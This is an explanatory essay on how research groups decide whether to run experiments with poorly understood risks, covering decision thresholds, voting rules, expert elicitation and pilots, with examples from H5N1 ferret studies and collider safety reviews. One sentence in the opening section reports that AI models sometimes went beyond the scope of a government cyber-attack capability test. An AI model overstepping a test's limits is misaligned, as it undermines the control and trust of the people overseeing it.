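# How research groups decide whether to run an experiment whose risks are poorly understood

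## The decision, its two errors and the four procedures

A go/no-go decision is a choice to run or refuse a proposed experiment. Research groups make such decisions constantly, and in most cases the worst outcome is wasted money and time. A few experiments could seriously harm people outside the laboratory, and for some of these nobody knows how likely the harm is. Scientists, safety committees, funding agencies and company executives still have to answer yes or no. They can take a majority vote, require unanimity, appoint someone to argue against the experiment, or ask outsiders to judge it.

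The standard biological example is a pair of studies from 2012, in which the teams of Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) reports that supporters expected better surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared an escape from the laboratory or a weapon that could kill millions. An AI example is a test of how well a model can break into computer systems. OpenAI reports that its models and another company's sometimes went beyond the scope of one such test, which the UK's AI Security Institute began on July 25, 2026. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "authorization" to mean approving steps in AI research, such as costly training runs and the scaling up of experiments, whose effects would be severe or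 hard to undo if the approval were a mistake.

### Measured risks and poorly understood ones

If thousands of identical parts have run for years, the share that failed gives engineers a good estimate of the chance that the next one will fail. A new type of part has no such record, so they must rely on experts' guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses this contrast to explain a distinction from decision theory. People decide "under risk" when they have the relevant probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when they lack them or have only a range, such as "between 10% and 40%".

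The line between well-understood and poorly understood risks is not sharp. Only the fair dice and coins of textbooks have exactly known probabilities, so anyone who gives a single figure for a real hazard is simplifying. This does little damage for a well-documented part, but much more for a poorly understood risk, which is a possible harm whose probability or size nobody can estimate from a record of similar cases.

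The dispute over the ferret experiments shows how far apart risk estimates can be. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two critics of the research, used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Selgelid cites both estimates, which differ by a factor of at least three million. Much of the difference depends on how far one trusts Fouchier's precautions, and one cannot judge those from the accident records of other laboratories.

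Officials who write rules for such work have the same difficulty. In its July policy on high-risk biology, the United States Government (2026) counts research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The definition excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no number, so two reviewers could both apply it faithfully with very different probabilities in mind.

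### False go and false no-go

A group can err by running an experiment it should have refused (a false go) or by refusing one it should have run (a false no-go). In the simplest case, the experiment is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which when the group decides. Running a safe experiment brings a gain, B, and running an unsafe one brings a loss, L.

| | The experiment is safe | The experiment is unsafe |
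|---|---|---|
| The group runs it | gain of B | false go: loss of L |
| The group refuses it | false no-go: the group forgoes B | no gain and no loss |

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, an economic analysis of how organisations select projects, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) call rejecting a good project a Type I error and approving a bad one a Type II error. These labels are easy to confuse because in statistics they swap if the null hypothesis is that the project is bad rather than good.

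The two errors are rarely equally harmful. If a mechanic suspects a serious defect in an aircraft engine, grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay, while flying with a defective engine may kill everyone on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to explain why the usual standards of scientific proof can be poorly suited to safety decisions. Scientists demand strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, and they would generally rather miss a real effect than announce a false one. Under that standard, they would disregard inconclusive signs that a substance is poisonous, but a person deciding whether to allow the substance may reasonably act on evidence much weaker than proof.

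A false no-go is also easier to undo than a false go, which could release a virus that nobody can recall once it has spread. Influenza researchers suspended their gain-of-function work (research that gives an organism new or stronger properties) in January 2012 and ended the moratorium in February 2013. Molecular biologists had similarly paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

Refusing an experiment can also do harm. When the US policy of July 2026 ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, the American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Such losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients a refused experiment would have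 saved.

### The threshold

Once a group has put values on B and L, it can work out how sure of safety it needs to be. Call p the probability that the experiment is unsafe. If the group runs the experiment, it gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. If it refuses, nothing changes. On average, running is therefore worth

(1 − p) × B − p × L.

This is above zero only when B is greater than p × (B + L). The group should run the experiment only when

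p < B / (B + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. It is 50% when the loss is as large as the gain, about 9% when the loss is ten times the gain, and about 0.1% when it is a thousand times the gain. Both L and B measure the difference between running the experiment and refusing it, so the group has to include any dangers of refusing, such as a natural pandemic that the research would have helped to control.

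Doctors use the same reasoning when they decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. In an example from *How do physicians decide to treat*, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a sore throat once a streptococcal infection seems likely enough. *The threshold model revisited* traces the method to Pauker and Kassirer, who assigned a value to each of four outcomes (ill or well, treated or untreated) and looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the benefit of treatment to patients who have the disease and harm is its harm to those who do not. Refusing an experiment corresponds to treating a patient. It avoids L if the danger is real and gives up B if it is not, so the medical formula becomes 1 / (1 +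 L/B), which equals B / (B + L).

There are good reasons not to apply the formula mechanically. A group that did so would accept any gamble with a positive average result, however bad the worst one. Selgelid imagines a die that costs the player $100,000 on a six and pays $20,001 on any other number. The average gain is 83 cents a roll, but almost nobody would or should play. In his flu example, expected deaths are 10 million if an experiment is refused and 9.66 million if it is run, but running it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people. A group following the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it would refuse the experiment. Selgelid considers that rule too cautious for general use because it ignores the benefits lost by refusing and the probability of the worst outcome. A group that especially fears catastrophe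 can keep the threshold and give L a higher value.

The more serious problem is that the group does not know p. Selgelid considers expected-value calculations impractical for gain-of-function policy for this reason. But the alternatives also depend on likelihood. A moderate precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid actions that might cause a catastrophe, still needs some level of likelihood at which it takes effect. And a group can use a threshold without knowing p exactly. If the threshold is 1% and the credible estimates run from 2% to 10%, the group should refuse whichever estimate is right. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the group has learned that its decision depends on narrowing them.

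### A committee of seven

To compare the procedures under equal conditions, suppose seven people must decide whether to run an experiment, and their vote is final. They initially put the chance that it is unsafe at 5%. Each then studies the proposal and reaches a judgement that is right 70% of the time, so a member approves a safe experiment with probability 0.7 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. A safe run gains B = 1 and an unsafe run loses L = 100, so the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%.

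The starting probability of 5% is about five times the threshold, so on that figure alone the committee should refuse. Running the experiment would be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 on average. A 5% risk would be acceptable only if the loss were less than 19 times the gain.

One member's approval does not change this. The probability that an experiment of this kind is safe and the member approves it is 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5%. The probability that it is unsafe and the member approves it is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%. If the member approves, the chance that the experiment is unsafe is therefore 1.5 / 68, or about 2.2%, still more than twice the threshold. The committee can justify going ahead only by combining several judgements, and the result then depends on how it counts them.

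This set-up follows the model of Sah and Stiglitz, in which equally able members vote yes or no and a project goes ahead once it has a required number of approvals. The members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement of the facts. Their errors are independent, an optimistic assumption for colleagues who read the same documents. The 5% and the 70% are invented, and a real group facing a poorly understood risk would not have such figures.

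### Four procedures

Under majority rule, the experiment runs if more than half of the voters approve, so at least four of the seven. Under unanimity rule, it runs only if all seven approve, so each member holds a veto. A supermajority rule requires a number in between, such as six. Sah and Stiglitz show that in a committee of fixed size, requiring more approvals reduces false gos and increases false no-gos. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an essay on who controls AI development, describes an example of unanimity rule. Before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch, whether or not the person who called it could persuade the others.

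Designated dissent gives a person or team the task of arguing against the proposal. It affects what members hear before they vote, but not how the votes are counted. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the proposal's approval. They also want a record of whether the decision-makers accepted, overrode or ignored it. If someone records the objection only after the decision, the record proves only that people heard it.

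Outside review is judgement by people who do not belong to the group or institution proposing the experiment. An outside panel also needs a rule for counting its members' votes.

Majority and unanimity are rules for counting votes, designated dissent determines who must object, and outside review determines who judges. A group can therefore combine these procedures. For example, the committee of seven could ask one member to prepare the case against the experiment, require six approvals, and then send the proposal to an outside panel that decides by majority.

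Such combinations protect less than they seem to when the parts share a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion, but a single fire in the hall can destroy them all. Similarly, a committee and an outside panel can both fail if they rely on the same flawed risk assessment.

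### Advisory and binding review

An advisory reviewer makes a recommendation to whoever decides, while a binding reviewer can stop the experiment by refusing it. Economists who study organisations make much the same distinction. *Safety Nets against Corruption* contrasts an advisory system, in which the superior hears the advice but may do as he sees fit, with a hierarchy in which a subordinate can reject a proposal but cannot give it final approval.

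Each binding reviewer adds a veto. Suppose two such reviewers must both approve an experiment, and each is independently right 70% of the time. Compared with using one reviewer, this lowers the chance that an unsafe experiment gets through from 30% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but it also lowers the chance that a safe one does from 70% to 49% (0.7 × 0.7). An advisory reviewer adds information, which prevents an error only if the person who receives it acts on it.

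The US policy of July 2026 contains both kinds of power. For research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work, the lead scientist and a review body at the institution assess the risks and benefits. An independent body outside the institution then makes what the United States Government calls a "final recommendation", but this is advisory, because the funding agency makes the decision. The agency's power is to withhold funding. The policy encourages, but does not require, institutions that take no federal funds to set up equivalent oversight.

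Outsiders have even less power over AI experiments. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. According to Pistillo and colleagues, consequential go/no-go decisions inside the companies rest with chief executives, chief scientists, other senior staff and safety committees. It is not always clear which of them decide and which advise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' published safety rules, found that Anthropic had created a Responsible Scaling Officer post without specifying whether the officer was responsible for all the company's AI risks or had an advisory role.

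The effect of a voting rule depends on whether the committee decides or only advises. If the committee of seven makes the final decision, a unanimity rule lets any member stop the experiment. If it only advises a chief executive, the executive can run an experiment that all seven opposed.

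## Describing the possible harm and the options before a vote

Committee members can disagree about whether an experiment is safe because they are imagining different accidents. Before voting, they should agree on a written account of how the experiment could cause harm, with a range of probabilities for each step. They should also write down what evidence would change those ranges and what options they have besides running the full experiment or refusing it.

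Physicists wrote such an account before starting up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange matter that could convert surrounding matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for such a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage. The collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would need a negative charge to attract atomic nuclei. The reviewers gave reasons to think each condition unlikely.

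A list like this lets people discuss one step at a time. But if the same theory makes all four steps look unlikely, a mistake in it could mean that several of them are more likely than the group estimated. The group should therefore note which steps rest on a shared assumption.

Many of the figures will be rough guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind them when they warned against the launch. It argues that people must work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice.

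### The chance that the risk assessment is wrong

Suppose a committee receives a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The committee needs the overall chance, which is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

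In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of harm is also one in a thousand. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation to lower the one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk. The committee would gain more from having someone check the argument.

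The chance that a risk assessment is flawed is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. None of these figures measures how often risk assessments fail, and many small errors don't change a conclusion, but the figures make one in a thousand seem a modest guess for the chance of a flaw.

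A reviewer can look for flaws in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in the theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

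One objection to the formula is that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk. This is a reasonable concern when the estimate is 10%, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one. This makes the written chain of steps more important, because someone has to judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the committee should believe the report, the risk in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

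### The collider reviews

The physicists who reviewed RHIC had both theoretical reasons to rule out a strangelet and evidence from cosmic rays, the fast particles that strike everything in space. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that cosmic-ray iron nuclei had hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies reached in earlier accelerators, and the Moon has survived. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while one made in a head-on collision could be nearly at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. The three physicists used the observed number of supernovae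 to derive an upper limit on the risk of about two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that derivation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to how the reviewers used such limits. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he notes that the first version of the RHIC review said limits as weak as one in 10,000 over ten years left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers later tightened their weakest limit to one in 100,000. Even within that limit, the risk could amount to an average of 60,000 deaths among the six billion people then alive. The true risk could be far lower, but the limit alone is not reassuring. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew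 the phrase and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, though they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation. He wanted people, including experts with no stake in such an experiment, to agree on an acceptable limit well before it took place.

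When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) published a correction to an earlier safety argument. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* argued that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody is left to make observations on a planet that has been destroyed. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, and they used the Earth's late formation to calculate a new limit of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators. Kent raised a basic objection to this correction in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a planet faces the same danger each year after it forms, its date of formation is not evidence of how large the danger is.

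The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, raised fears that it could create microscopic black holes. CERN's management commissioned a review from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued that the LHC could not make black holes at all under Einstein's theory of gravity. If space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make them, but they should decay at once. If they did not decay, cosmic rays would have made them too, and white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have. The reviewers estimated that collisions in nature had already matched those of 10³¹ LHC programmes.

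Using several layers of argument protects against a mistake in any one of them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, ruled out black holes in present-day accelerators using theoretical assumptions that advances in string theory later undermined. The LHC reviewers' argument from surviving stars does not depend on those assumptions.

Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no conceivable danger but gave no probability. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that. Ord and colleagues instead asked what one would have to believe to accept running the LHC. If society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000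 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had made a case for a figure that low and that the review by Ellis and colleagues should not be the last word.

Their numbers are illustrations, and the layers are a partial answer. A flaw in one layer leaves the others in place, so disaster would require several to fail together. How likely that is depends on how much the layers have in common, which a committee can ask physicists about. Both colliders later ran for years without harm, but that would almost certainly have happened even if the risk had been one in a million.

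### Two estimates of pandemic risk

The rival estimates for ferret-transmissible influenza show how writing out each step of an estimate can help people find where they disagree. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) started from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years in the United States, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

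To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The lowest rates give about 17 million deaths, but they report 2 million. This is probably a misprint, because their figure of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year also fits a low end of about 20 million.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier estimated that the chance for his own laboratory in Rotterdam was about 40 million times lower at each end of the range. The table shows where that factor comes from.

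| Assumption | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | fewer than 1 in 70,000 person-years, with 10 people in the laboratory | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | no adjustment | infections at least 10 times rarer | 10 times |
| Vaccine and antiviral drug | no adjustment | 65% and then 80% fewer infections | 14 times |
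| Virus released by an infected worker | no adjustment | 100 times less | 100 times |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | about 100 times fewer contacts | 100 times |
| Spread between people | like pandemic influenza | half as transmissible | 2 times |

Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier wrote that nobody knew how much safer the precautions made his laboratory and that he was assuming a factor of at least 10. He cited clinical studies for the amount of virus a treated worker would release, but the factor of 100 he used for it was also an assumption.

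In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's figure of 10 arbitrary and estimated that vaccination and drugs would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100. They also said Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many of the workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines or prompt treatment. They objected, too, that he had excluded the four recorded infections because they involved bacteria but kept the bacterial laboratories' years of work in the total.

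Their most important criticism is that the factors Fouchier multiplied together are not independent, because one unnoticed error can remove several of them. Prompt drug treatment and quarantine both work only if someone notices the exposure. All of the laboratory's precautions fail if a sample leaves the building by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless.

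In a later exchange, which began with *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. This gave a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. With a 10% chance that an infection starts a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does, the average toll is 4,200 deaths. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier objected that only a handful of laboratories did such work and that the 10% ignored his other precautions. He agreed that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains, and that safety measures cannot prevent deliberate theft.

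The argument-failure formula can roughly combine the two estimates. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's reductions fail together, and that if they do, the risk is 0.01%, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. The combined risk is then about one in ten million per laboratory per year, which is about 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure and a thousandth of his critics' lowest. A committee that doubted the precautions more would get a result closer to the critics' figures. It could also ask for evidence on the steps that most affect the estimate, such as blood tests to show how often workers catch an infection without noticing.

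The two sides also disagreed about whether results in ferrets apply to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among humans. His critics replied that the experiments were supposed to help predict human pandemics, so doubting the danger on these grounds also weakened his case for the benefit. A committee should use the same assumption when it estimates the harm and the benefit.

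### Collecting estimates from experts

A committee that lacks good records has to ask people for their judgement. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that expert judgements often come from informal and largely untested procedures, although there is evidence that structured ones do better. The best-known structured procedure is Delphi, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see what the others answered, and revise. IDEA, a newer version of Delphi, stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

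1. Each member receives the same precisely worded question, such as "What is the chance that at least one worker becomes infected within a year?" Members study the evidence alone and privately write down a lowest plausible figure, a highest one and a best guess.
2. An organiser shows everyone the answers without names. The members discuss why they differ, share evidence and clear up any words they have understood differently. They do not try to agree on a number.
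3. Each member privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates by a formula chosen beforehand.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biology. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort anyone's judgement.

The formula used to combine the members' estimates can determine the decision. Suppose the seven members put the chance that the experiment is unsafe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1.7%, 7% and 25%. The mean is 5%, the figure the committee starts from in the running example, and it is well above the threshold of about 0.99%. The median is 0.5%, which is below the threshold and would be the same if the member who said 25% had said 2%. Using the median would therefore disregard a danger that only this member knows about, but using the mean would let one member's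 misreading of the question block the experiment. The committee should use the discussion to find out which of these explains the high estimate, and it should choose the formula before anyone sees the numbers.

Tests of the method are encouraging but concern easier questions. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped to develop IDEA, reports that groups using it accurately predicted which scientific findings other teams would be able to replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which the method performed well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The organisers of such tests can score many predictions because they learn the answers within a reasonable time, but no one can do this for estimates of a one-in-a-million catastrophe. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers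 who run trials for rare diseases, warns that organisers cannot ensure that experts' beliefs are accurate, partly because of how they select the experts. It recommends checking the estimates against trial data when these become available. A committee can do something similar by also asking experts to estimate a few things that it can check soon, such as the number of minor accidents in the coming year.

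### Options besides yes and no

A proposal usually describes one experiment, and a committee that considers only that version may overlook a better one. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of research ethics. The principle permits an experiment that endangers human life only if safer means cannot provide the same benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that refusing an experiment frees its money and staff for other work, so the committee should compare the experiment's benefits with those of the next-best use of these resources. The committee can also ask for a less dangerous organism or stronger containment, or wait for better evidence.

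A smaller first step can be worth taking even when the full experiment is not. For the committee of seven, the full run is worth −4.05. Suppose the group can first run a pilot that costs 0.1. If the experiment is unsafe, the pilot causes a loss of 1 and gives a warning 90% of the time. If the experiment is safe, there is never a warning. The group runs the full experiment only if it sees no warning. The value of this plan is

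−0.1 − (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 0.10 × 100) = +0.30.

The first two terms are the cost of the pilot and the average harm it does. The third is the gain from safe experiments, and the last is the loss from unsafe ones that the pilot misses. If the pilot produces no warning, the chance that the experiment is unsafe falls from 5% to about 0.52%, which is below the threshold.

This result depends heavily on the pilot catching 90% of unsafe cases. At 84% the plan breaks even, and below that the group does better to refuse at once. The pilot might also be the wrong test. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it cannot reveal the danger at all, the catch rate drops from 90% to 81% and the plan is worth −0.15.

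Pilot experiments most often mislead because they are too small. None of the six ferrets that caught Fouchier's altered viruses through the air from other ferrets died. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that this result is compatible with a death rate as high as 46%. Their rule of thumb for larger numbers is that if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A group that wants to rule out a 1% failure rate therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure.

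A pilot can also miss dangers that appear only at full scale or under different conditions, as when a virus behaves differently in ferrets and in people. For some experiments, the small version carries most of the risk. Researchers have to make an altered virus before they can test whether drugs work against it, and a single infected worker could start an outbreak even if the study used only a few ferrets. In the example, the pilot loses only 1 when the experiment is unsafe, but its value would be negative if it could lose 100, like the full run.

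### Stopping rules

A group that starts with a pilot should decide what result would make it stop before it sees any results. Large clinical trials offer a model. A data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial examines the results at planned points while the trial is running. Its members can see how patients on each treatment are doing, while the researchers running the trial usually cannot. The board may recommend stopping because the treatment is harming patients, because it is already clearly better than the alternative, or because the trial has little chance of giving an answer. In most trials, the sponsor makes the final decision.

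Trial statisticians set the stopping rules in advance partly because testing the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If they test a useless treatment once at the usual 5% level, the chance of wrongly concluding that it works is 5%. If they test it at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%. They therefore require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early for benefit. They often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm, because waiting for more could harm patients. A rule written in advance also makes it harder for people who have put years into a project to explain away a bad result.

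The committee of seven could write down what measurement counts as a warning, who will read it, and what evidence would justify restarting. It could also let that person stop the work immediately, without a vote. This rule is easy to follow in the example, where a warning is always right. But if 10% of safe experiments also gave a warning, an experiment with a warning would have only about a 32% chance of being unsafe, so most warnings would be false. The committee should still stop, because 32% is far above its threshold of 0.99%. Members who had not worked this out beforehand might well dismiss the warning as a probable false alarm.

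Stopping rules work in clinical trials because harm usually appears patient by patient, so the board can act before it reaches everyone. They don't help when the harm happens all at once or spreads before anyone detects it. Nobody could have stopped the Castle Bravo nuclear test after the bomb detonated, and by the time a laboratory notices that a worker has caught a new influenza virus, the worker may already have passed it on.

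## Majority, supermajority or unanimity

After a committee agrees on what could go wrong, it must decide how many members have to approve the experiment. The best-known result on group voting, Condorcet's jury theorem, supports a simple majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered people voting on a question that has one right answer. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

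If every voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, among seven 87% and among 25 about 98%. When voters are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among seven is right 29% of the time. Members of a research group could be usually wrong about a hazard that none of them has seen cause harm, because they may all tend to underrate it.

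The theorem assumes that wrongly approving an experiment is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, that people vote for what they believe, and that their errors are independent. A committee judging a dangerous experiment can't rely on any of these assumptions.

### How many of the seven should have to agree

The table shows how the committee of seven would perform under each rule if its members voted honestly and independently. The last three columns give the average value of each rule when an unsafe run loses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times what a safe run gains. Refusing every experiment has a value of zero.

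| Approvals required | Unsafe experiment runs | Safe experiment runs | Value, L = 100 | Value, L = 1,000 | Value, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 (majority) | 12.6% | 87% | +0.20 | −5.47 | −62.2 |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 65% | +0.47 | −0.83 | −13.8 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 33% | +0.29 | +0.12 | −1.58 |
| 7 of 7 (unanimity) | 0.02% | 8% | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.03 |

In a group of seven, requiring five approvals instead of four stops more than three-quarters of the unsafe experiments that a majority would let through, but also about a quarter of the safe ones. Raising the requirement from six to seven is a much worse trade-off. It stops few unsafe experiments, because few get six approvals, but it blocks three-quarters of the safe experiments that six votes would have allowed. Unanimity gives each member a veto, which is the reverse of a situation in which any one group can go ahead alone.

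The committee can also find the best rule without filling in a table. It starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the experiment is safe. A member is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to approve a safe experiment as an unsafe one, so each yes vote multiplies the odds by that number and each no vote divides them by it. After k yes votes and 7 − k no votes, the odds of safety are

19 × (0.7/0.3)^(2k − 7).

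The committee should run the experiment only if these odds are greater than L/B. They are 44 to 1 after four yes votes, 241 to 1 after five, 1,314 to 1 after six and 7,155 to 1 after seven. The committee therefore needs five yes votes when L is 100 and six when L is 1,000. When L is 10,000, even a unanimous vote is not enough, and the committee would need more members, better evidence or a safer version of the experiment.

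After a 4–3 vote to approve, the experiment has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, the same as after a single yes vote, because three of the yes votes cancel the three no votes. When L is 100, the committee loses on average by acting on a 4–3 result, and majority rule has a positive value only because most of the experiments it approves pass by more than one vote.

### A blind spot that everyone shares

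Now suppose the members' errors are not always independent. In one case in ten, all seven miss any hazard and vote yes whether or not the experiment is safe, perhaps because they relied on the same faulty measurement. In the other nine cases, they judge independently, as before.

| Approvals required | Unsafe experiment runs | Safe experiment runs | Value, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 21.3% | 89% | −0.22 |
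| 5 of 7 | 12.6% | 68% | +0.02 |
| 6 of 7 | 10.3% | 40% | −0.14 |
| 7 of 7 | 10.0% | 17% | −0.34 |

At least 10% of unsafe experiments now go ahead under every voting rule. Under unanimity, the share is one in ten, up from about one in 4,600 when the members were independent. Unanimity also becomes the worst rule in the table, because it still blocks most safe experiments.

Because of the blind spot, a unanimous yes is weaker evidence of safety than a 6–1 vote. Seven yes votes leave a 2.9% chance that the experiment is unsafe, about three times the threshold of 0.99%. A 6–1 vote leaves a chance of only about 0.08%, because one member's no shows that the blind spot was absent and the other six judgements were independent. If the committee ran experiments that got five or six approvals and refused those that got seven, the value of its decisions would rise from +0.02 to +0.35.

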